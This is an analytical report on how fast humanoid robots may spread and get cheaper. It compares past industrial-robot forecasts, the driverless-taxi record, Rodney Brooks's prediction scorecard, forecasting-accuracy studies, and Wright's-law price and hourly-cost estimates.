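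Komatsu was right about one product, the robot vacuum cleaner. He expected it to spread steadily and become cheaper because people would buy it for its usefulness and not out of curiosity, and it became the first household robot to sell in the millions. It was cheap and could already do its one task, whereas most of the ¥1.5 trillion depended on machines that didn't yet work well enough.

Others have voiced similar hopes before and since. In 1991, the Los Angeles Times quoted Walter Weisel, a former robot company president, who expected personal robots in health care to "dwarf" industrial robots once the market got going. In 2007, Bill Gates compared robotics to the early personal computer industry and imagined a robot in every home, though he said nobody could be sure when or whether this would happen. SoftBank later sold Pepper, a talking humanoid on wheels, to homes and businesses, but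 stopped production in 2020 after making about 27,000.

### World forecasts and China

Forecasts of the world market have also tended to be too high, but some were fairly close. In 1996, the International Federation of Robotics expected sales to rise from 75,500 robots in 1995 to 143,000 in 1999. Sales grew 24% in 2000 to almost 99,000, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*, so 1999 sales must have been about 80,000. The forecast for 1999 was therefore nearly 80% too high.

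A later forecast was more accurate. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* gives a prediction of 892,000 robots in use worldwide at the end of 2003, up from 743,000 at the end of 1999. The later estimate for 2003 was about 800,000, so the forecast was less than 12% too high. But the number of robots in use is easier to forecast than sales, because most of those robots are already in use when the forecast is made. The number was predicted to grow by 149,000 and grew by about 57,000.

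This error was smaller than the uncertainty from not knowing how long robots last. Statisticians usually assumed 12 years of service, which gave an estimate of about 848,000 robots worldwide in 2004. Assuming 15 years raised the estimate to 1.12 million. Long-range humanoid forecasts have the same problem, since few humanoids are old enough to show how long they last.

Robot use in China grew much faster than U.S. or Japanese experience after 1990 would have suggested. American Machinist reported that Chinese companies installed only 4,500 industrial robots in 2005. The Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries* lists 256,463 in use in China in 2015 and 649,447 in 2018. The association's figure for 2024 is 2.03 million, more than four times as many as in Japan. A forecaster who took Japan's stagnation in the 1990s as a sign that the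 world market was nearly full would have missed most of the growth.

Growth in China's robot stock has nonetheless slowed, from 35% in 2015 to 30% in 2018 and 15.5% in 2024. The number of robots added each year was fairly stable between 2022 and 2024, at about 254,000 to 275,000. As in the United States in the late 1980s, percentage growth falls when yearly additions stop rising, even if the market remains large.

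### Humanoids at the same pace

Industrial robots were once about as numerous as humanoids are now. Tani's figures for eight leading countries total about 47,000 in 1982, compared with roughly 57,000 humanoids shipped by September 2026. The world had 650,000 industrial robots by the end of 1995, according to Robotica, which implies growth of about 22% a year. The actual rate was probably a little lower, because the 1995 figure covers more countries and uses a somewhat wider definition of robots in Japan.

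If the number of humanoids grew by 22% a year, it would reach about 370,000 at the end of 2035. Morgan Stanley forecasts 13 million, or 35 times as many. Japan's robot stock grew faster in its early years, from 1,000 in 1974 to 93,000 in 1985, or by about 51% a year. At that rate, there would be about 2.6 million humanoids at the end of 2035, a fifth of the bank's forecast. But Japan started with far fewer robots than there are humanoids now. Its stock passed the present number of humanoids in 1984, and from then until 1998 it grew by an average of only about 14% a year, using Kusuda's figure of 410,000 for 1998.

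Industrial robots may be too pessimistic a guide to humanoid deployment. Most do one job in a fixed place, and the robot itself is well under half the cost of a working unit (typically 30% in 1995). A humanoid that could use existing tools and learn new tasks without much engineering would avoid some of the installation cost and have many more possible uses. The high forecasts depend on makers achieving this, just as the forecasts for 1990 depended on robots learning to assemble products.

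## What do driverless cars and studies of forecasting accuracy show?

Driverless taxis arrived two to eight years later than their makers promised, and several companies gave up before carrying a paying passenger without a driver. The services that did start have grown fast recently, and Waymo, the largest American operator, has roughly doubled its fleet each year since early 2025. Driverless cars are the closest recent comparison for humanoids, because both are costly machines that AI must control safely around people. Studies of technology forecasts in general are more encouraging, but they mostly test whether something became possible, and rarely how many units customers bought.

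### What companies promised

| Company | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | First taxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft | September 2016 | Most of its rides driverless within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
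| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022 |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars built in two years, with service from 2020 | About 4,000 vehicles of all types in October 2026 |
| Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, came closest on timing. It planned to launch a public service in 2018 and did so that December, but with employees behind the wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, about two years late.

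Brooks wrote that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. One of its cars then dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and shut Cruise down in December 2024. Looking only at Waymo therefore makes the industry's record seem better than it was.

Forecasts of fleet size missed by more than forecasts of dates. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the fleet size it forecast in 2018 about five years late. Tesla's forecast of a fleet of a million was wrong by a far larger factor, as the company still has a few thousand cars at most.

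### Fleets in late 2026

Operators count their fleets in different ways. Pony AI, a Chinese company, publishes a total in its accounts, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The figure for its competitor WeRide comes from 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026). The best available number for Tesla comes from the Texas vehicle register, which IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) summarised in mid-November. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) gives Waymo's number of metropolitan areas, and 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026) gives the number of cities for Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service.

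| Operator | Vehicles | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 (October) | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (September) | several large Chinese cities, and Zagreb |
| WeRide | over 1,800 (July) | over 60 cities in 13 countries |
| Tesla | 1,507 registered in Texas (November) | mainly Austin and Dallas |
| Apollo Go | – | 30 cities |
| Zoox (Amazon) | – | small areas of San Francisco and Las Vegas |

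The four known driverless fleets add up to about 10,000 vehicles. Makers have shipped more than five times as many humanoids, but only about 10,700 had gone to possible commercial users by mid-2026. By that measure, the two industries are about the same size.

Registered cars are not necessarily in service. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Waymo had 1,321 cars on the same register in mid-November. Yet Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), put only about 500 Waymo cars in its four Texan cities at the start of September. Either Waymo's Texan fleet more than doubled in ten weeks or many of the registered cars were not yet in service.

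Distance driven is a better measure of useful work. Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 558,000 in Tesla's best week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Few humanoid makers publish anything comparable, such as hours of paid work.

### Slow start, fast growth

Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a fifth of their total since 2020. Its fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, or about 100% a year. Pony AI added 793 cars in one quarter, which increased its fleet by 40%, according to 钛媒体's *小马智行三季报*. Another quarter like that would take its fleet past the year-end target of 3,500.

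Tesla's late start also led to rapid growth. Its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By October, they were driving more than half a million miles in a week. Extrapolating from Tesla's first year of service would not have predicted this growth.

A company's growth plans can be too ambitious even after its service works. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that Waymo wants 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling its fleet in about ten weeks. In 2021, Baidu planned to take Apollo Go to 65 cities by 2025, but it had reached only 30 by October 2026.

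Larger fleets also created problems that had not appeared in small trials. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. A humanoid maker that relies on remote helpers could have the same problem, because one change in a customer's warehouse might confuse every robot there at once.

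Fast growth has not yet made the business profitable. Pony AI had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, although Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that individual cars now cover their own running costs in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Part of the company's robotaxi revenue comes from delivering vehicles to partners rather than from fares.

A delay affects humanoid forecasts more in the near term than in the long term. If numbers double every year, a five-year delay divides the total on any given date by 32, which would reduce Morgan Stanley's forecast of 13 million robots in 2035 to about 400,000. By 2050, growth on the bank's path has slowed to about 10% a year, and at that rate a five-year delay would cut its forecast of a billion robots by only about 38%. A forecaster can be badly wrong about 2035 and still be fairly close for 2050, provided that the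 robots eventually work and demand is as large as expected.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. He used three labels:

- "No earlier than" a year means that the event will not happen before then.
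- "By" a year means that it will have happened by then.
- "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050.

Brooks marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He later added a category for events that appear to have happened but depend on human help that companies had not promised. His main example is Waymo, whose cars drive themselves most of the time but have remote staff to advise them and gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

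His dates for driverless taxis were much more accurate than the companies'. He expected the first limited service in a major American city no earlier than 2021, and services in ten such cities no earlier than 2025. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix about three months before 2021 began. According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), the company served five cities in 2025 and 14 by September 2026.

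In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that by the middle of 2026 he had scored every prediction dated before 2030 and had 19 left, five of them marked "not in my lifetime".

The scorecard has weaknesses as evidence. Brooks grades himself, and his wording often leaves room for judgement. Of the 19 dates in his table on cars, 15 are "no earlier than" and one is "by". A forecaster who gave distant "no earlier than" dates for everything would almost never be wrong, but would tell readers little about when anything will happen. For example, Brooks predicted dedicated motorway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, and there are still none.

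Brooks also scored seven predictions before their dates had passed. One is about a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, and another is about a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house. He expected neither before 2028 and argued that nobody had convincingly demonstrated either. He also ruled out driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, because he couldn't see Waymo going from ten cities to 50 in a year. Waymo had reached 15 metropolitan areas by October and was preparing about a dozen more, so he will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

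Some of his errors were pessimistic. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's passengers can already do so within its service areas, though with remote staff in the background. In January 2026 he also wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Nine months later, its cars were driving hundreds of thousands of miles a week without a monitor.

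### His prediction for humanoids

In 2025, Brooks made a new set of ten-year predictions, which run to 1 January 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that humanoids' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands", and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers develop new types of mechanical systems.

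The first part of Brooks's prediction would be wrong if a robot on general sale could handle unfamiliar objects, tools and fastenings nearly as well as a person. A laboratory demonstration would not be enough, because the prediction is about robots that customers can deploy. The second part would be wrong if customers routinely used full-size walking humanoids within reach of people, with a good safety record and no fundamentally new mechanics. Brooks doesn't define a threshold for "pathetic" or "too unsafe", so ideally someone else should set one before 2036.

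The prediction doesn't include a robot count, so makers could ship millions of humanoids with wheels and simple grippers without contradicting it. But it conflicts with forecasts that humanoids will take over most factory and household work by 2035, since much of that work requires good hands. Brooks's older table lists dexterous hands as generally available between 2030 and 2040, with "I hope!" after the later date.

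Brooks has long experience of robots, but he also has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, because his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete for some of the same work. His record on driverless cars is a reason to take his scepticism seriously, although it doesn't prove that he can predict how fast humanoids will develop.

### Studies of past technology forecasts

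One forecaster's record is a small sample, so several researchers have scored large sets of forecasts by many people. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues tested how nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better at predicting when something would happen, and experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate.

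Fye and colleagues found two results that favour humanoid forecasts. Predicted events were as likely to happen early as late, and forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. They could not explain the second result from their data. Both results concern dated events, such as a machine first performing a task, whereas the American robot forecasts for 1990 were about sales. Those forecasts failed even though the machines already existed.

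Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, studied longer-range forecasts in 2018. They had experts rate the accuracy of individual forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, a horizon of 20 to 30 years. Overall, the forecasts were quite accurate. Those about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

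Richard Albright found a similar division in 2002, when he assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. About 80% of those in computing and communications had come true, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady, long-lasting trends in the underlying components. Humanoids need progress in AI models, which resemble the technologies that forecasters have predicted well, and in hands, batteries and joints, which resemble those they have predicted poorly.

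Forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Those with strong forecasting records gave an average of 2.3%, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Past delays in robotics therefore don't show that every part of a humanoid robot will take longer than forecast.

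In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that existing studies don't show whether people can forecast well over periods of ten years or more. He looked for past forecasts of that length that would allow a fair test, but many were too vague to score. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, had weak incentives to be accurate, and left no simple baseline, such as "no change", for comparison.

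Humanoid forecasts pass some of his tests. Morgan Stanley's figure of a billion robots in 2050 is precise and checkable, but the bank attaches no probability to it. Bank of America's statement that the number "could reach" three billion by 2060 would be consistent with almost any result. Roland Berger's two scenarios are more useful, but they also lack probabilities.

A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues did use probabilities. It scored judgements made in 1988 and 1997 about political events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise in robots may likewise help with some parts of a humanoid forecast, such as battery life, but not with others, such as household demand.

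### Choosing a comparison

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as a guide. The table below applies growth rates from several candidate classes to the roughly 57,000 humanoids shipped by September 2026, assuming all are still in use. The last column assumes the number stays at 57,000 for five years and then grows at the same rate.

| Comparison | Growth per year | Humanoids at the end of 2035, growth from now | Growth after five years |
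|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, leading countries and world, 1982–1995 | 22% | 370,000 | 130,000 |
| Falcon 9 launches | 38% | 1.1 million | 220,000 |
| Industrial robots in Japan, 1974–1985 | 51% | 2.6 million | 330,000 |
| Electric cars, range of fitted rates | 40–86% | 1.3–18 million | 240,000–800,000 |
| Waymo's fleet, 2025–2026 | about 100% | 35 million | 1.1 million |

Morgan Stanley's 13 million is within the range of the third column but about 12 times the highest figure in the last column. The delay matters as much as the choice of growth rate. A flat five years is too pessimistic for total numbers, since laboratories, schools and event companies will keep buying. It is more reasonable for productive deployment, because 57,000 robots in 2031 would be more than five times the number that has recently gone to possible commercial users.

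Driverless cars are the best guide to when humanoids will become useful. In both cases, an impressive demonstration came years before a reliable service, because the machine had to handle rare situations. Humanoids have some advantages, since they can make mistakes such as dropping a box without killing anyone, and a factory owner can start using them without a city's permission. But a general-purpose humanoid has to do many tasks with hands that are still under development, while a driverless car only has to drive and was built on a vehicle that already worked.

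For growth after that point, electric cars are a better guide than Waymo, whose doubling has lasted less than two years and started from a small fleet. Industrial robots are a better guide in a more pessimistic case, where each humanoid still needs its own engineering work. Morgan Stanley expects driverless taxis to remain far less common than humanoids. According to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), it has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach 1 million by 2035, a thirteenth of its world forecast for humanoids that year. Humanoids should be cheaper and have more uses, but driverless taxis already earn fares.

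## How fast will humanoid robots get cheaper?

If humanoid prices follow the pattern of Japanese industrial robots in the early 1980s, a robot that costs $35,000 today will cost about $8,200 once makers have built a billion. Solar panel prices have fallen more than twice as fast with each doubling of production, but the cost of materials and assembly would probably keep humanoid prices from falling that quickly. Recent price cuts are a poor guide to the long-term trend because many come from smaller and simpler robots. The purchase price is only part of the cost of an hour's work, and installation and supervision could soon cost more than the robot.

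### Wright's law

Forecasters often predict the price of a manufactured product with Wright's law, which Theodore Wright described for aircraft in 1936:

P = B·N^(−b)

P is the price of one unit, N is the number of units made so far, B is the price the formula gives for the first unit, and b sets how steeply the price falls. Doubling N multiplies the price by (2N)^(−b) / N^(−b), which equals 2^(−b). The learning rate, or the percentage fall in price for each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, the price falls by about 20% with each doubling.

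Increasing the total number of robots built from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the price by the same percentage as increasing it from 1 million to 2 million. A young industry doubles its total often, so its prices can fall quickly for a few years and then much more slowly.

Tani included such a curve in the model behind his forecasts of Japan's robot stock. Between 1980 and 1985, the cumulative production of advanced industrial robots rose from about 3,300 to 84,800, and their average price fell from 12.6 million yen to 7.7 million. The best fit was a b of 0.146, which means the price fell 9.6% with each doubling of cumulative production. The curve fits the data closely, but the data are only six annual prices. Tani also left out the 1970s, when prices were unstable and lower than in 1980. Including those years would have made the decline look slower.

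### Learning rates of other products

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b for 51 products. Its estimates give the following learning rates, with Tani's figure added for comparison.

| Product | Price fall per doubling |
|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 5% |
| Advanced industrial robots, Japan | 10% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% |
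| Laser diodes | 17% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 23% |
| Solar panels | 23% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 38% |
| Transistors | 44% |

Prices fall fastest in electronics, where engineers can keep fitting more components onto the same piece of silicon. They can't shrink a robot's arms the same way if the robot still has to lift boxes. The data set also covers cars, but that series measures performance instead of price.

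Early studies suggested that the cost of manufactured goods typically falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, but Lafond and colleagues attribute that figure to a biased choice of products. 钛媒体's *2026年，人形机器人关键零部件成本降了多少？* gives 15% as the general rule and argues that it doesn't yet apply to large industrial humanoids because makers build too few of them. But Wright's law has no minimum volume. A company that goes from 100 robots to 800 has doubled its cumulative production three times, although its costs may be too erratic at that stage to show a clear trend.

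### The price after a billion robots

Makers have shipped a little over 50,000 humanoids. Going from 50,000 to 1 billion is a 20,000-fold increase, or 14.3 doublings. The table shows how the cost of a robot that starts at $35,000 would change under four learning rates.

| Learning rate | After 1 million robots | After 100 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $28,000 | $19,900 | $16,800 |
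| 9.6% | $22,600 | $11,500 | $8,200 |
| 15% | $17,300 | $5,900 | $3,400 |
| 20% | $13,300 | $3,000 | $1,440 |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe for a full-size robot. Roland Berger expects one to weigh 65 to 80 kg, so it would have to sell for about $20 per kilogram, including its motors, gears, battery and computer. Roland Berger also projects that the body actuators (the motorised joints) alone will cost $1,265 for a small, simple humanoid in 2035.

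Materials are one reason for a price floor. Humanoid makers buy so little of the world's aluminium, copper and steel that doubling robot production hardly affects their prices. Some raw materials also haven't become cheaper over the long term. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that coal costs about as much after inflation as it did in 1890. If $5,000 of the original $35,000 were for materials and assembly work that never got cheaper, a 20% learning rate on the rest would bring the robot's price to about $6,200 after a billion robots, more than four times the figure in the table.

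The banks' forecasts don't require such fast learning. Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid's price to fall from $200,000 to $50,000 in rich countries by mid-century, according to humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*. That is a drop of about 9% per doubling over 14.3 doublings. Bank of America's forecast that parts costs will halve between 2025 and 2030 implies a drop of about 10% per doubling, if its shipment forecast is right. Reaching Morgan Stanley's price of $15,000 for robots from Chinese supply chains would require a 17% drop per doubling from a starting price of $200,000, but only 6% from $35,000.

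### How well learning curves predict prices

Farmer and Lafond tested a simpler method, which extends a product's past yearly price trend and ignores production. They took 53 products that had become cheaper and made forecasts from many past dates, using only the previous six years of prices each time. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The average squared error, measured in logarithms, grew roughly in proportion to:

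τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from errors in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With five past changes, the second term is larger for any forecast of more than five years.

Products that became about 10% cheaper each year also tended to vary in price by about 10% around that trend. The table shows the typical forecast error for such a product with six years of data. About a third of forecasts would miss by more than this. The errors are calculated with Farmer and Lafond's full formula, which allows for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

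| Years ahead | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 5 | a factor of 1.5 |
| 10 | a factor of 2 |
| 24 | a factor of 4.7 |

A forecast of $8,200 for 2050 would therefore have a range of about $1,700 to $39,000, which includes the possibility that the price doesn't fall. Even this range is somewhat optimistic, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 products that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 2026 can't yet know whether humanoids will belong in that group.

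Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law on nearly the same products and found it only slightly more accurate than a time trend. Production of most products grows at a fairly steady rate, so predicting a price drop for each doubling of cumulative production gives similar results to predicting one for each year. The test assumed that future production was known, whereas forecasters of humanoid prices have to predict it too. However, a large error in predicted production leads to a much smaller error in price. At a 9.6% learning rate, a robot would cost about $16,100 in 2050 if makers had built 10 million by then, and $8,200 if they had built 1 billion.

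Wright's law also doesn't prove that production causes prices to fall. Lower prices increase sales too, and some improvements come from other industries. Depth cameras for robots cost 70% less than two years ago, 钛媒体 reported, largely because makers of robot vacuum cleaners buy so many. This would have made humanoids cheaper to build even if none had been sold.

### Current prices

Humanoids now sell for about $1,450 to $300,000. The cheapest in the table below is a small model that 钛媒体 found on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. In the same article, a supplier of robot joints gave the price range for industrial humanoids and said they had cost about a million yuan a year earlier. 差评's *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (2026) gives the current price of Unitree's basic G1. The flagship G1's price is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in 龙's *SemiAnalysis深度研报：宇树将主导全球机器人产业*. The figure for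 Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is based on orders for about 1,000 robots worth over $300 million, described in 陈's *宇树的610亿发行市值，多少属于机器人，多少属于人形故事* (2026). These orders run for several years and probably include software and service.

| Robot | Price in yuan | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Small consumer humanoid | 9,998 | about $1,450 |
| Unitree G1, basic version | 85,000 | about $12,300 |
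| Unitree G1, flagship version | – | $27,300 before tax |
| Industrial humanoid, China | 500,000–700,000 | about $72,000–$101,000 |
| Agility Digit, multi-year order | – | over $300,000 |

The cheapest robot already costs as little as a full-size one would after a billion units had been built, assuming the 20% learning rate. Its maker kept the price low mostly by leaving out precise sensors and using fewer joints.

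Companies disagree about the cost of a humanoid that can do useful work. The Chinese maker EngineAI puts it below 100,000 yuan (about $14,500), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). A supplier of wheeled bases told 钛媒体 that a working wheeled humanoid costs about 150,000 yuan to build, and broke that figure down by part.

| Part | Cost now (yuan) | Target for a robot under 100,000 yuan |
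|---|---|---|
| Arms | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Wheeled base | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Hands | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Everything else | about 20,000 | – |

### Which parts are getting cheaper

Actuators are the largest expense in a walking humanoid. Each combines a motor, a gearbox, sensors and control electronics, and a robot has 25 to 35 of them. SemiAnalysis puts them at 50% to 70% of parts costs. Roland Berger expects them to make up $4,000 of the $11,000 in parts for a full-size robot in 2035, or 36%. Hand actuators would add about 12% across all humanoids, leaving about half for computing, sensors, batteries, the frame and other parts.

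Suppliers reported these price changes to 钛媒体 for the year to June 2026:

- Force sensors fell by more than 60%, from 20,000–30,000 yuan to 5,000–8,000.
- Battery packs fell by about 25%.
- One company's complete joint modules fell by 10% to 15%, partly because the share of core parts that passed inspection rose from about 85% to over 98%.
- Another company's motors, planetary gears and machined structural parts each fell by more than 10%.

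Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, adds that prices of precision parts have fallen less. The cost of joints, the biggest expense, has therefore fallen more slowly than the cost of sensors. By IDC's counts, cumulative humanoid shipments went through about two and a half doublings over the same year. A 10% to 15% fall in the cost of joints is therefore 4% to 6% per doubling, less than Tani's rate. The comparison is rough because the cost figures come from one supplier and other kinds of robots use similar joints.

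### Price cuts without learning

Unitree's accounts show how much a change of model can affect average prices. The company sold five humanoids in 2023, all of them full-size H1s at nearly 600,000 yuan each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. It then introduced the smaller G1 and sold 410 humanoids in 2024. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* reports an average price of 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, down 35.7%. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives total sales of 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. Fitting Wright's law to these prices would give a learning rate of about 12%.

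Production costs fell much less than the average price. 虎嗅网's *宇树科技IPO过会，哪些大佬赢麻了？* (2026) reports that Unitree's cost per humanoid fell 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200. That is about 2% per doubling if the first figure is for 2023, and 4% to 5% if it is for 2024. Most of the fall in the average price therefore came from selling a cheaper model and accepting a smaller profit on each robot.

Following a single model avoids part of this problem. Unitree cut the price of the basic G1 by 14% in 2026, from 99,000 yuan to 85,000, while its cumulative output roughly doubled. But one price cut is weak evidence of learning when the seller has a large profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts for a flagship G1 cost $8,976, a third of its price, so Unitree could lower the price considerably without lowering its costs.

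Unitree's four-legged robots have a longer record than its humanoids and share many components and suppliers with them. The four-legged robots' average production cost fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025. Counting from the 2,403 sold in 2022, the cost fell about 15% with each doubling of cumulative sales, although part of the drop may be because the average robot became simpler. Together with Tani's 9.6%, this makes a drop of 10% to 15% per doubling a reasonable assumption for humanoids, at least until materials become a large part of the cost.

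Direct subsidies to buyers explain little of the recent price cuts. A subsidy lowered the price of the JD.com robot by about 5%, to just under 9,500 yuan. Government help for robot companies, such as cheap land and loans, could have a larger effect, but that effect isn't visible in a robot's price.

Losses are a bigger concern. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, reports that makers are cutting prices while much of the industry is unprofitable. In 2025, UBTech lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 2 billion, and Leju lost 78 million on 258 million, according to 陈. But Unitree's competitors had an average gross margin of 44%, so their products sold for well above the direct cost of making them. The losses come from research, marketing and other overheads. Larger sales could cover these costs without a price rise, but a company whose sales stay small would eventually have to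 charge more or close.

### Limits on supply

Roland Berger's baseline of 10 million robots a year in 2035 would require 250 million to 350 million actuators. That is about 300 times the capacity of one Chinese company, which told 钛媒体 that it could make over a million joint modules a year by late 2026. Factories can expand a great deal in nine years, but Roland Berger found that suppliers were hesitant to invest and that most smaller ones needed at least one or two more years to reach mass production. Precision gearboxes and powerful motors already have long delivery times, even for trials.

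Precision screws could run short for some designs. In a linear actuator, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. Screws that can take the repeated shocks of walking need very accurate grinding, which is slow and requires specialised machines. If each robot had ten such actuators, making 10 million robots a year would require 100 million screws. Makers can avoid the problem by using only rotating joints, and a joint supplier told 钛媒体 that the industry was converging on such designs or a few other standard ones.

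Rare-earth magnets are harder to avoid, because they make electric motors strong enough to move a joint and small enough to fit inside it. If each robot needed 2 kg of magnets, 10 million robots a year would use 20,000 tonnes. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them. Robot makers outside China therefore face political risk as well as the cost of new mines and factories.

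Trade barriers could cancel much of the benefit of learning. Roland Berger says that export controls and American restrictions on Chinese technology make critical parts two to three times as expensive. If this applied to all body actuators in its 2035 robot, the robot's parts would cost a total of $15,000 to $19,000 instead of $11,000. At a 9.6% learning rate, production would have to double three to five times to make up the difference.

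### Cost per useful hour

Roland Berger projects that a humanoid priced at $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 will cost about $2 an hour to operate. The hourly cost depends on how long the robot lasts, how many hours it works and how much help it needs. Past robots needed costly preparation. Tani used a Japanese survey to estimate that a complete system cost 2.07 times the price of the robot. In *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, Ayres (1989) wrote that the engineering for a new application could cost up to twice as much as the robot.

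The table estimates the hourly cost for three of the prices calculated above. It uses these assumptions:

- The robot works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year and lasts five years, for a total of 20,000 hours.
- Integration, which includes installation, engineering and extra equipment, costs $37,450. This is Tani's ratio applied to the $35,000 robot, and it stays the same when the robot gets cheaper.
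- The robot needs new hands every year, in line with Roland Berger's finding on how fast they wear out. They cost 13% of the robot's price, as in the wheeled robot above.
- One person, who costs the employer $30 an hour, supervises ten robots.

| Cost per hour | $35,000 robot | $8,200 robot | $1,440 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $1.75 | $0.41 | $0.07 |
| Integration | $1.87 | $1.87 | $1.87 |
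| New hands | $1.17 | $0.27 | $0.05 |
| Supervision | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $7.79 | $5.55 | $4.99 |
| Total for an hour's human work, at half a person's speed | $15.58 | $11.10 | $9.98 |

A 77% cut in the robot's price lowers the hourly cost by only 29%, and a cut to $1,440 lowers it by 36%. The supervision figure is a guess, but one supervisor for every five robots would add $3 an hour, more than the purchase price of the most expensive robot in the table adds. Tani's rule that a robot system costs 25% to 33% of its initial price each year gives about $4.50 to $6 an hour for the $35,000 robot. The first three rows of the table add up to $4.79, within that range.

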